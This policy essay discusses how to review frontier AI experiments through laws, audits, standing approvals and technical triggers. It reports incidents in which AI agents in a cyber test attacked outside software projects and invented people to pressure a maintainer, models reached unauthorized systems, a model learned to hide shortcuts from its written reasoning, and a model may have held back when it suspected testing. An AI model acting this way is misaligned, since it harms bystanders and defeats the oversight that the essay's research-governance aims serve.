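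Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. In that time, the hypothetical laboratory would run 36,000 experiments, 360 of them dangerous. Regulators need time to write standards and hire people, but they could start with the simplest duties, such as registering the largest training runs.

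### The case for regulating developers

These bills reflect a disagreement about whether rules should target models or the companies that make them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, who later worked in the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argue for targeting companies. They think a law should apply to a developer based on characteristics of the company, such as spending over $1 billion a year on AI research, and should then deal with all its risky activities together.

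They first argue that training compute is a weak trigger for regulation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which did much better at mathematics and coding because it had been trained to reason at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at those subjects and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Giving such a model more time to think also improves its answers, and training compute doesn't measure that.

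Compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or count a run twice if it fails and restarts. They also point out that a company could use a covered model to discover a better design, then train a new model with that design using much less compute. The new model may be more dangerous than the old one and still fall below the threshold.

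Legislators could name the dangerous abilities instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is premature because researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. They add that such properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. A rule that applied only to models with a dangerous ability would also encourage companies not to look for one. The company Coglianese and Lazer describe avoids searching its operations for the same reason.

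Their argument is strongest on dangers that don't belong to any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method that a company failed to protect, or an employee might sabotage the safety systems. Two models could also be dangerous together when neither is alone, such as a very capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons and a weaker model that has the knowledge. Someone who reviewed each model separately could approve both.

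The last argument for regulating companies rather than models is practical. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten companies at the frontier in the United States, and companies change more slowly than their models do. Legislators without technical training can also follow a company's spending fairly easily. The United States already regulates banks and insurers largely as organizations, because a bank's safe product can quickly become risky if the bank is badly run. It regulates drugs one at a time, and a pill already on the pharmacy shelf doesn't usually become more dangerous when its maker is badly run.

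They discuss two objections. The first is that companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that with so few companies the trick would be obvious. The second is that dangerous abilities might spread to smaller developers that the rule doesn't cover. They admit they have no very good answer to this, and argue only that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

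The July FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested a law might do as a step toward a fuller version of their idea. It defines a large developer as one that has trained a model above the compute threshold and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

The most important objection for research review is that a sound organization can still run a dangerous experiment. Johns Hopkins had a valid assurance when a volunteer died in one of its studies. A regulator might correctly conclude that the hypothetical laboratory is careful and well run, but still not know which 20 of next month's 2,000 experiments to worry about.

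Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that their trigger only determines which companies the law covers, and that a law can cover a company because of its size and still require close scrutiny of particular activities. They suggest, for example, that a developer might report to the government at regular intervals and also disclose any major decision in between that is likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. This could include a new form of training. They also mention independent auditors for especially risky decisions.

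This is a good reply, but it brings back triggers and referral, which are weak because the company decides what counts as major. The company can also disclose a decision without waiting for an answer. Regulating developers is a sound way to choose whom to watch, but a regulator needs a further rule to stop a particular experiment.

### Following a framework and having a good one

If the organization is what gets approved, outsiders have to be able to judge it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, distinguishes between checking that a company follows its framework and checking that the framework is adequate. Suppose a framework calls for 50 questions to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor checking compliance confirms that the company asked all 50 and recorded the answers, while one checking adequacy assesses whether the questions would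 reveal a dangerous model.

Compliance is much easier to check, since the auditor can work from records, but it is also less reassuring. Most of the meat and poultry plants that US inspectors reviewed in depth had incomplete hazard analyses, and a plant could perfectly follow a plan based on one of these without addressing the hazards it had missed.

The July FRONTIER Act requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year to check that it complies with its framework. Only "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, also need a licensed verification organization to assess whether the framework is adequate.

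Under the July text, adequacy depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. IRBs also weigh risks against benefits, but only for a single study. An auditor of a frontier model would have to compare, say, faster drug development with a small chance of a pandemic, and two honest auditors could easily disagree by a factor of 100.

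The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The regulator must revoke a verifier's license if models it verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to carry out. This is better than letting a verifier approve everything without consequence, but it might also lead verifiers to protect themselves with very long lists of recommendations, which would make the important ones hard to find.

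*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) reports growing support for outside assessment among policymakers, companies and advocates. There is less evidence on how well outsiders can do these assessments. Some of the best comes from the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

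Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm caused by models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

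METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This counts against relying on published documents alone, since a careful reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring. It also shows that an outsider with access can learn something useful.

The review gives less support for approving an organization on its overall safety case. Even with unusual access and expertise, METR could offer only a best guess. Its agreement also depended on the models being too weak to do much harm. That can change with the next model, even if the company's staff, procedures and safety framework stay the same. An approval given on those grounds should end when the company trains a substantially more capable model, even if its expiration date is later.

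This is a single review by METR of one part of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic cooperated. A company with more to hide would probably have shown METR less. Other developers may have better or worse evidence.

### One experiment under all these rules

A researcher at a large AI company might want to fine-tune an unreleased model on laboratory instructions for growing viruses, to find out how much the model could help a bioterrorist so that the company can build better safeguards. The researcher might plan to finish the experiment in two days and then delete the model. This kind of work is useful, but someone else should look at it before it begins.

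Under SB 53, the company's framework may well cover this kind of testing, but the company doesn't have to show the test plan to anyone outside beforehand. California might eventually receive a summary of risks from internal use that includes a sentence about the testing.

In Europe, the fine-tuned model would not need its own report if it never went on the market. The experiment's results might appear in the report on the model that customers get, after the experiment ends. The current US release process and the MONITOR Act wouldn't apply either, because the company isn't going to release this version.

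The FRONTIER Act's July text comes a little closer to per-experiment review. A company's framework would have to cover decisions about using models internally, and an auditor would later check whether the company followed it. The regulator could also suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but would first have to learn that the experiment existed. A "substantial modification" would require a new risk assessment, but the bill defines the term to cover changes in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, so fine-tuning a model for two days and then deleting it wouldn't count.

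The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because government evaluators would test models before internal deployment. Whether they would test this one depends on what counts as deployment. A model that 5,000 employees use every day clearly counts as deployed, but one that a single researcher trains, questions and deletes may not. If it did, the evaluators would have to test thousands of experimental models a month. Even then, they would test the model after training, when it already has the dangerous ability and someone could steal it.

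Several of these rules would apply to the experiment if it went badly wrong. SB 53 requires a company to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The July FRONTIER Act counts theft of a frontier model and loss of control over one as incidents, but not a model deceiving its developer during a test designed to bring out deception. This is sensible, because researchers who had to report every such deception would soon stop running the tests.

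Some legislators want rules for the experiments themselves. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add model containment requirements to the bill after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These requirements would apply during experiments and, like biosafety levels, would set conditions for many experiments at once without requiring a decision on each.

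Most of these rules wouldn't apply if the researcher worked at a university and fine-tuned a freely available model, because a university doesn't train models on that scale or spend $1 billion on AI. The NIH guidelines, by contrast, cover many small university laboratories. Frontier AI laws cover the organizations most likely to have the most dangerous models, but they let those companies decide whether anyone has to approve the researcher's two-day experiment before it begins.

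## Which AI experiments a standing approval can cover

Frontier AI laws mostly leave oversight of a researcher's two-day experiment to the company. Some universities and companies have bodies that review AI research before it begins, but the best-documented one also reviews something larger than a single experiment.

In its first year, Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) examined 41 proposals for grants from a large AI institute at the university (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). Researchers attached a short statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them. After the institute chose the proposals it wanted to fund, a panel of professors from fields such as computer science, medicine and philosophy read them. The institute held back the money until the researchers had completed the process. The panel could recommend against funding,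 but the institute made the final decision.

The panel went back to the researchers at least once about every large proposal and 29% of the small ones. Its comments on 35 small grants most often raised harms to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of affected people, dual use (the chance that others will use the work for harm) and unrepresentative data. In a survey, 58% of researchers said the ESR had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. This is encouraging, but the researchers were judging a process that controlled their funding, and the ESR could have influenced their designs without necessarily making them safer.

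The ESR reviews funding proposals, which are usually larger than a protocol and smaller than a research program. One of the paper's examples is an AI system meant to keep students from dropping out. Before anyone has settled on data or a model, a panel can ask whether the system will concentrate on the students who are easiest to keep. It can't ask about later training runs that nobody has thought of yet. A review like this could approve the purpose of a research program, but a separate process would have to decide which experiments that approval covers.

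Companies have published less about their reviews. Microsoft Research has had an ethics review program since 2013, and Bernstein and colleagues took it as a model because it considers effects on communities and societies as well as individuals. Google says it worked with its Responsibility and Safety Council, among other groups, on the safety of Gemini Robotics, a family of models. At least some of the council's work therefore concerns something much larger than a single experiment.

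### A sweep on a small model

Suppose a team trains a small language model 300 times on public text, changing only the learning rate and the batch size. A case reviewer would see the name of a data set and a table of numbers for each run, and would learn almost nothing new after the first.

A standing approval should cover this work, and it shouldn't trigger per-experiment review. The approval would specify a maximum model size, the permitted data and a compute limit for the whole sweep. It shouldn't fix the range of settings, since researchers often need to widen it.

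The scope of a standing approval should list the settings that may vary, because in many training programs the settings file also specifies the data set and the rule for scoring the model's answers. An approval to change "any setting" would let researchers replace a data set of cooking recipes with one of virus protocols. Software can compare each settings file with the list before the run starts.

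### A small model trained to misbehave

Safety researchers sometimes train a model to do something bad so they can study it. They might teach a small model to answer honestly until it sees a certain phrase and then lie, to test whether a detector can spot the difference. Researchers call these models "model organisms", by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study.

A case reviewer would see an alarming title, but the experiment is usually fairly safe. A model too weak to plan a cyberattack doesn't gain that ability by learning to lie. The risk depends more on how capable the starting model is, what the team connects it to, and where its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and outputs go afterwards.

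"Any training meant to make a model behave badly" would therefore be a poor trigger for full review. Though easy to write, it would send much of safety research to the board. If the invented laboratory ran 200 such experiments a month, full reviews would take 1,200 hours, more than its board has. Teams would also have a reason to make their work sound milder to avoid review.

A standing approval could instead permit the work if the team starts with models from a list of weak ones, works in an environment without internet access, and labels the trained models, and if nobody uses those models' outputs to train anything else. Using a stronger starting model would trigger a referral, as would planning to publish the weights or the training data. Publishing the data can be riskier than publishing the weights, because someone else could use the data to train a much more capable model.

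These triggers can miss risks from an experiment's methods. A team that teaches a small model to evade monitoring may develop a method that also works on large models, even if it never publishes the weights or data. The laboratory could add a trigger for methods that make models harder to monitor, but researchers would often have to judge whether it applied.

### A hacking test with the internet on

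The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a serious incident in July 2026 during what it considered a routine test. Agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full capabilities.

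AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The behavior began on July 25. Security staff noticed strange traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within an hour.

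Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, so a reviewer of the individual experiment would have seen a plan much like earlier ones. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In effect, it was working under an informal standing approval that had gone out of date. The models had become more capable while the method stayed much the same, so a rule that required review only when the method changed would have missed the problem.

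A trigger for any test that combined a new model, open internet access and disabled safeguards would have sent this one to a reviewer. The reviewer might still have approved it, since AISI says it didn't anticipate behavior this severe. But even without predicting exactly what would go wrong, the reviewer could have asked why the agents needed the whole internet to download a few tools, or requested a short pilot with someone watching. Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs. At that rate, a ten-run pilot would have had about a 90% chance of showing the problem at least once. This estimate is rough because some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

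AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid such behavior, but a written ban might not have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to see what would have stopped the model. They edited the summary that the model works from during a long task, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. They note that operators would often put such limits in their instructions, not in a summary, so the result may not apply fully to an ordinary ban.

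They also questioned the models directly. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where, when asked separately, they said that attacking would harm real people. A reviewer who interviewed the model before approving the test could easily have been reassured. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A standing approval that covers agents therefore needs limits enforced by software or hardware, because an agent may read a written limit and still exceed it.

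The trigger also has to depend on the test's actual connection, not on what the plan states. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Someone filling in a form with the question "Does this test use the internet?" would have honestly given the wrong answer. Anthropic also had trouble identifying afterwards which tests had been online. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that had also had access. A later scan of roughly 481 million found no further cases as serious.

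OpenAI draws the same distinction between AISI, which deliberately left access on, and the testing company Irregular, where a similar error opened it. Software can detect either kind of access before a run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment.

Banning internet access altogether would also create a risk, because testers may underestimate a model and its developer may then release it with safeguards that are too weak. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that testers need conditions close to a real attack to measure what a model can do. If an experiment is referred to a board, the board can approve online access to a short list of sites.

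AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time they want it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and was ready to resume most of its evaluation work around October 1. AISI lost about two months of the tests that governments most want done, far longer than a review of the original plan would have taken.

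### A live study of persuasion

AISI has also run large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, and published the results in *Science*. A per-experiment reviewer of such a study would see how the researchers recruit participants, what they tell participants, which topics the model will argue about, and whether anyone corrects false claims afterwards. IRBs have reviewed similar psychology experiments for decades.

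A standing approval could cover a series of these studies, much as an umbrella protocol does. It might permit conversations on listed topics, held on the study's own website, with adult volunteers who know they are talking to an AI. Recruiting children, hiding the AI, or using personal information to tailor its arguments would trigger a referral. The Zurich researchers' experiment on Reddit would have been referred for the last two reasons.

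The trigger for human participants needs a clear definition. McKee describes a continuing debate over whether online workers who label training data count as research participants. Practice also varies between conferences. Among papers that collected data from people, 53.6% at NeurIPS reported independent ethical review, compared with 9.9% at AAAI. A laboratory could have a separate standing approval for ordinary labeling work, so that its board doesn't have to review each batch.

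This trigger can also miss people nobody meant to involve. The AISI hacking test had no volunteers, but a software maintainer became the target of a persuasion campaign. Asking whether anyone outside the team could receive the model's output would have caught both that test and the Reddit experiment.

An IRB may also approve a persuasion study without considering what happens to the model. If the researchers retrain it on the conversations that changed the most minds, the volunteers may be safe while the model becomes better at manipulating people. The HHS rule against considering long-range effects discourages the board from asking about this, so a second reviewer has to. A trigger for any training on persuasion results would send the retraining to that reviewer.

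### Agents that choose their own experiments

A reviewer can't read automated experiments in advance because no person has designed them. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) present The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas within a field its user chooses, writes code, runs the experiments, and writes a paper about them. They submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, with the organizers' permission. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and they withdrew it as planned.

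The University of British Columbia's IRB approved this test of peer review, in which people judged papers without knowing that a machine had written them. It made sense for an IRB to examine the test, but its approval doesn't show which experiments the system should be free to run. Yamada and colleagues list dangerous or unethical experiments among the risks of such systems.

The AI Scientist can start from code that people supply for a particular topic, or it can write all its own code. In the first case, a reviewer could read the supplied code and approve variations on it. In the second, the reviewer would be approving little more than a topic and the computer the system runs on. Yamada and colleagues report that the system sometimes implements its main idea incorrectly. A board that read only the system's plan might therefore approve one experiment while a different one ran, so software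 should check the submitted job itself.

Standing approval suits some automated research, even when agents choose the methods. Suppose a team asks agents to find training methods that make small open models more honest. The models are weak, anyone can already get them, and the researchers know what they want to measure. A standing approval couldn't list the methods, because the agents are looking for new ones, but it could name the models, cap the total compute, and require that agents have no internet access and can't change the code that scores their work. A person would read the results after a set number of jobs.

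The board should review a successful method before the team uses it on a model that customers or other researchers will rely on. Agents that work toward a score may find a method that makes a model look honest in the test without making it honest elsewhere. That mistake does little damage in a small model but much more in a product with millions of users. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, its regulator would have to decide whether a check every few hundred jobs counted as meaningful human oversight.

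### A penalty in the wrong place

In October 2026 Google described a failure that would have been very hard for any of these reviews to catch. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Developers also penalize models during training for shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which such a penalty was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

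Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report on the model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

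A case reviewer would almost certainly have approved this run. It was small and not part of any production model, and a penalty for shortcuts looks like a safety measure. The mistake was in how the training worked, and an accurate description of what the researchers intended would not have revealed it. Spending six hours on the plan instead of ten minutes would probably not have helped a reviewer find it.

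The usual triggers would also have missed it, because the run's size, connections and participants were all ordinary. A duty to report surprising results might not have helped either, because a 61% drop in talk of shortcuts looks like success unless someone separately counts the shortcuts themselves.

A narrower software check could have worked. Before a run starts, a program can list everything the scoring code reads and hold the job if the list includes the model's written reasoning. Someone could have written this rule earlier, because researchers already knew that punishing a model for what it writes can teach it to leave things out. But this kind of check works only if a laboratory has thought of the right rule, and the next accident may involve a part of the training code that no rule covers.

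The run did little harm because Google didn't build a product from it. If the laboratory reviewed each training method when moving it from small experiments into a major model, it would have a second chance to find such errors. By then there are results to examine, and there are far fewer methods to review than runs.

### What the triggers miss

Most of the obvious triggers for AI experiments catch something useful, but none is enough alone.

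| Trigger | What it misses | Can software check it before a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Small runs on dangerous data; large runs in several parts | Yes, if it adds up related runs |
| Measured capability | Abilities that appear during the run; dangers nobody has a test for | Only for the starting model |
| Network and tool access | Connections that nobody knows are open, if it relies on a form | Yes, by testing the connection |
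| Disabled safeguards | Models that never had any; training that weakens them | Yes, for filters the laboratory controls |
| Human participants | Bystanders; uses of the model after the study | Rarely |
| Release of weights | Theft; publication of data or methods | It can block uploads, but people usually decide on release later |
| Degree of autonomy | Dangerous experiments that people choose; supervisors who approve without reading | Partly, by counting jobs since a person last checked |

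Compute is the easiest to check and probably the least informative about danger. The hacking test involved no model training, and Google's run was small. A compute limit is still worth having as a guard against drift.

Measured capability is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to measure it. The results may also make a model look safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues think Anthropic's Opus 5.5 may have attacked less than earlier models partly because it more often suspected it was being tested. A low score on a hacking test is more reassuring if the model had no reason to hold back.

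A capability trigger should apply to open models as well as the leading companies' unreleased ones. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A university group can therefore download a model close to the frontier and remove its safeguards without asking anyone's permission.

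Combining triggers reduces false alarms. Suppose 200 of the invented laboratory's 2,000 monthly experiments use the internet, 100 run without safeguards, and 20 do both. A board that reviewed every experiment with either feature would have to read 280 plans, more than it has time for. If it reviewed only experiments with both, it would read 20 plans but miss any dangerous experiment with only one of the features. The laboratory should therefore restrict the other 180 experiments that use the internet to approved sites.

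These triggers apply before a company releases anything, and they are increasingly needed at that stage. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI wants to develop shared practices with companies rather than impose requirements. Triggers would be a good subject for that work, because if each laboratory writes its own list, each will have to discover the gaps by accident.

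### Prior approval and free speech

If a government required approval before research could start, American researchers might challenge the rule as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before anyone has spoken. US courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how the First Amendment would apply to a policy requiring approval before a company could train or release certain models, and to one letting the government classify AI research as secret.

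They expect the approval rule to survive a First Amendment challenge. They argue that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that even if it protects more, courts can accept a licensing procedure with proper safeguards. A rule that stopped scientists from publishing their findings would be much harder to defend. It would be a "classic prior restraint", and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

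Mark and Scher's main example is *Bernstein v. US Department of State*, from the 1990s. A researcher had written an encryption program called Snuffle and objected to needing a license to publish or teach it. A federal district court agreed that software could be speech. But the case never produced a binding precedent, and Mark and Scher think its reasoning applies narrowly, to software used directly in academic research.

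Running a hacking test on a live network is conduct, and the government can regulate it much as it regulates work with viruses. But an academic experiment is also part of how scientists find out what to say, so a rule that singled out a topic, such as "research on AI deception", would be easier to challenge than one about network access or disabled safeguards. Standing approval may help here. If the triggers for per-experiment review describe physical or technical facts, officials have less freedom to block work because they dislike its likely conclusions.

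The First Amendment restrains only the government, so this objection doesn't apply when a private company reviews its own employees' experiments or a private funder attaches conditions to a grant. Mark and Scher also favor both policies, and a lawyer for an AI company would probably be less confident than they are that courts would accept an approval rule. They think the slowness of federal rulemaking is the larger obstacle to such a rule, and that Congress would have to pass a new law first.

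### A sample scope

The scope below is an example for the invented laboratory, and its numbers are guesses that a real board would need to test. The sweep and most studies of small misbehaving models could start at once under this scope. The board would review the hacking test and the persuasion study before they start. The seventh rule would catch Google's mistake, but only because Google told other people about it.

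**Illustration: standing approval for research on small language models**

*The laboratory may do this work without further review:*

1. Train, fine-tune and test models of up to 3 billion parameters from the board's list of starting models.
2. Use data from the board's list of sources. New sources need approval from the safety officer, who doesn't work on the project.
3. Use up to 1,000 GPU hours per study. Runs that continue from the same saved model count together.
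4. Let AI agents choose and launch jobs within these limits. A person must read the results after every 200 jobs.

*The laboratory must send these experiments to the board before they start:*

5. Any test in which a model can reach the open internet, or in which someone outside the team could receive its output.
6. Any test with safeguards switched off on a model that isn't on the list.
7. Any training in which the score depends on the model's written reasoning.
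8. Any training on instructions for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or on records of what persuaded people.
9. Any study with volunteers, which also needs IRB approval.
10. Any release of weights or training data from a model trained to misbehave, and any use of a new training method in a production model.

*The laboratory must enforce and record the limits:*

11. Software tests the network connection and checks the compute, data and scoring code before each job. It holds any job that it can't classify until the safety officer has looked at it.
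12. The team stops and tells the board within 24 hours if a model improves noticeably at a listed dangerous task, or acts outside its test environment.
13. The laboratory keeps the original plan, the settings and the results of every job. Each month the board picks 30 jobs at random and reads them in full.

The approval ends after three months, after 5,000 experiments, or when the laboratory adds a more capable starting model to the list, whichever comes first.
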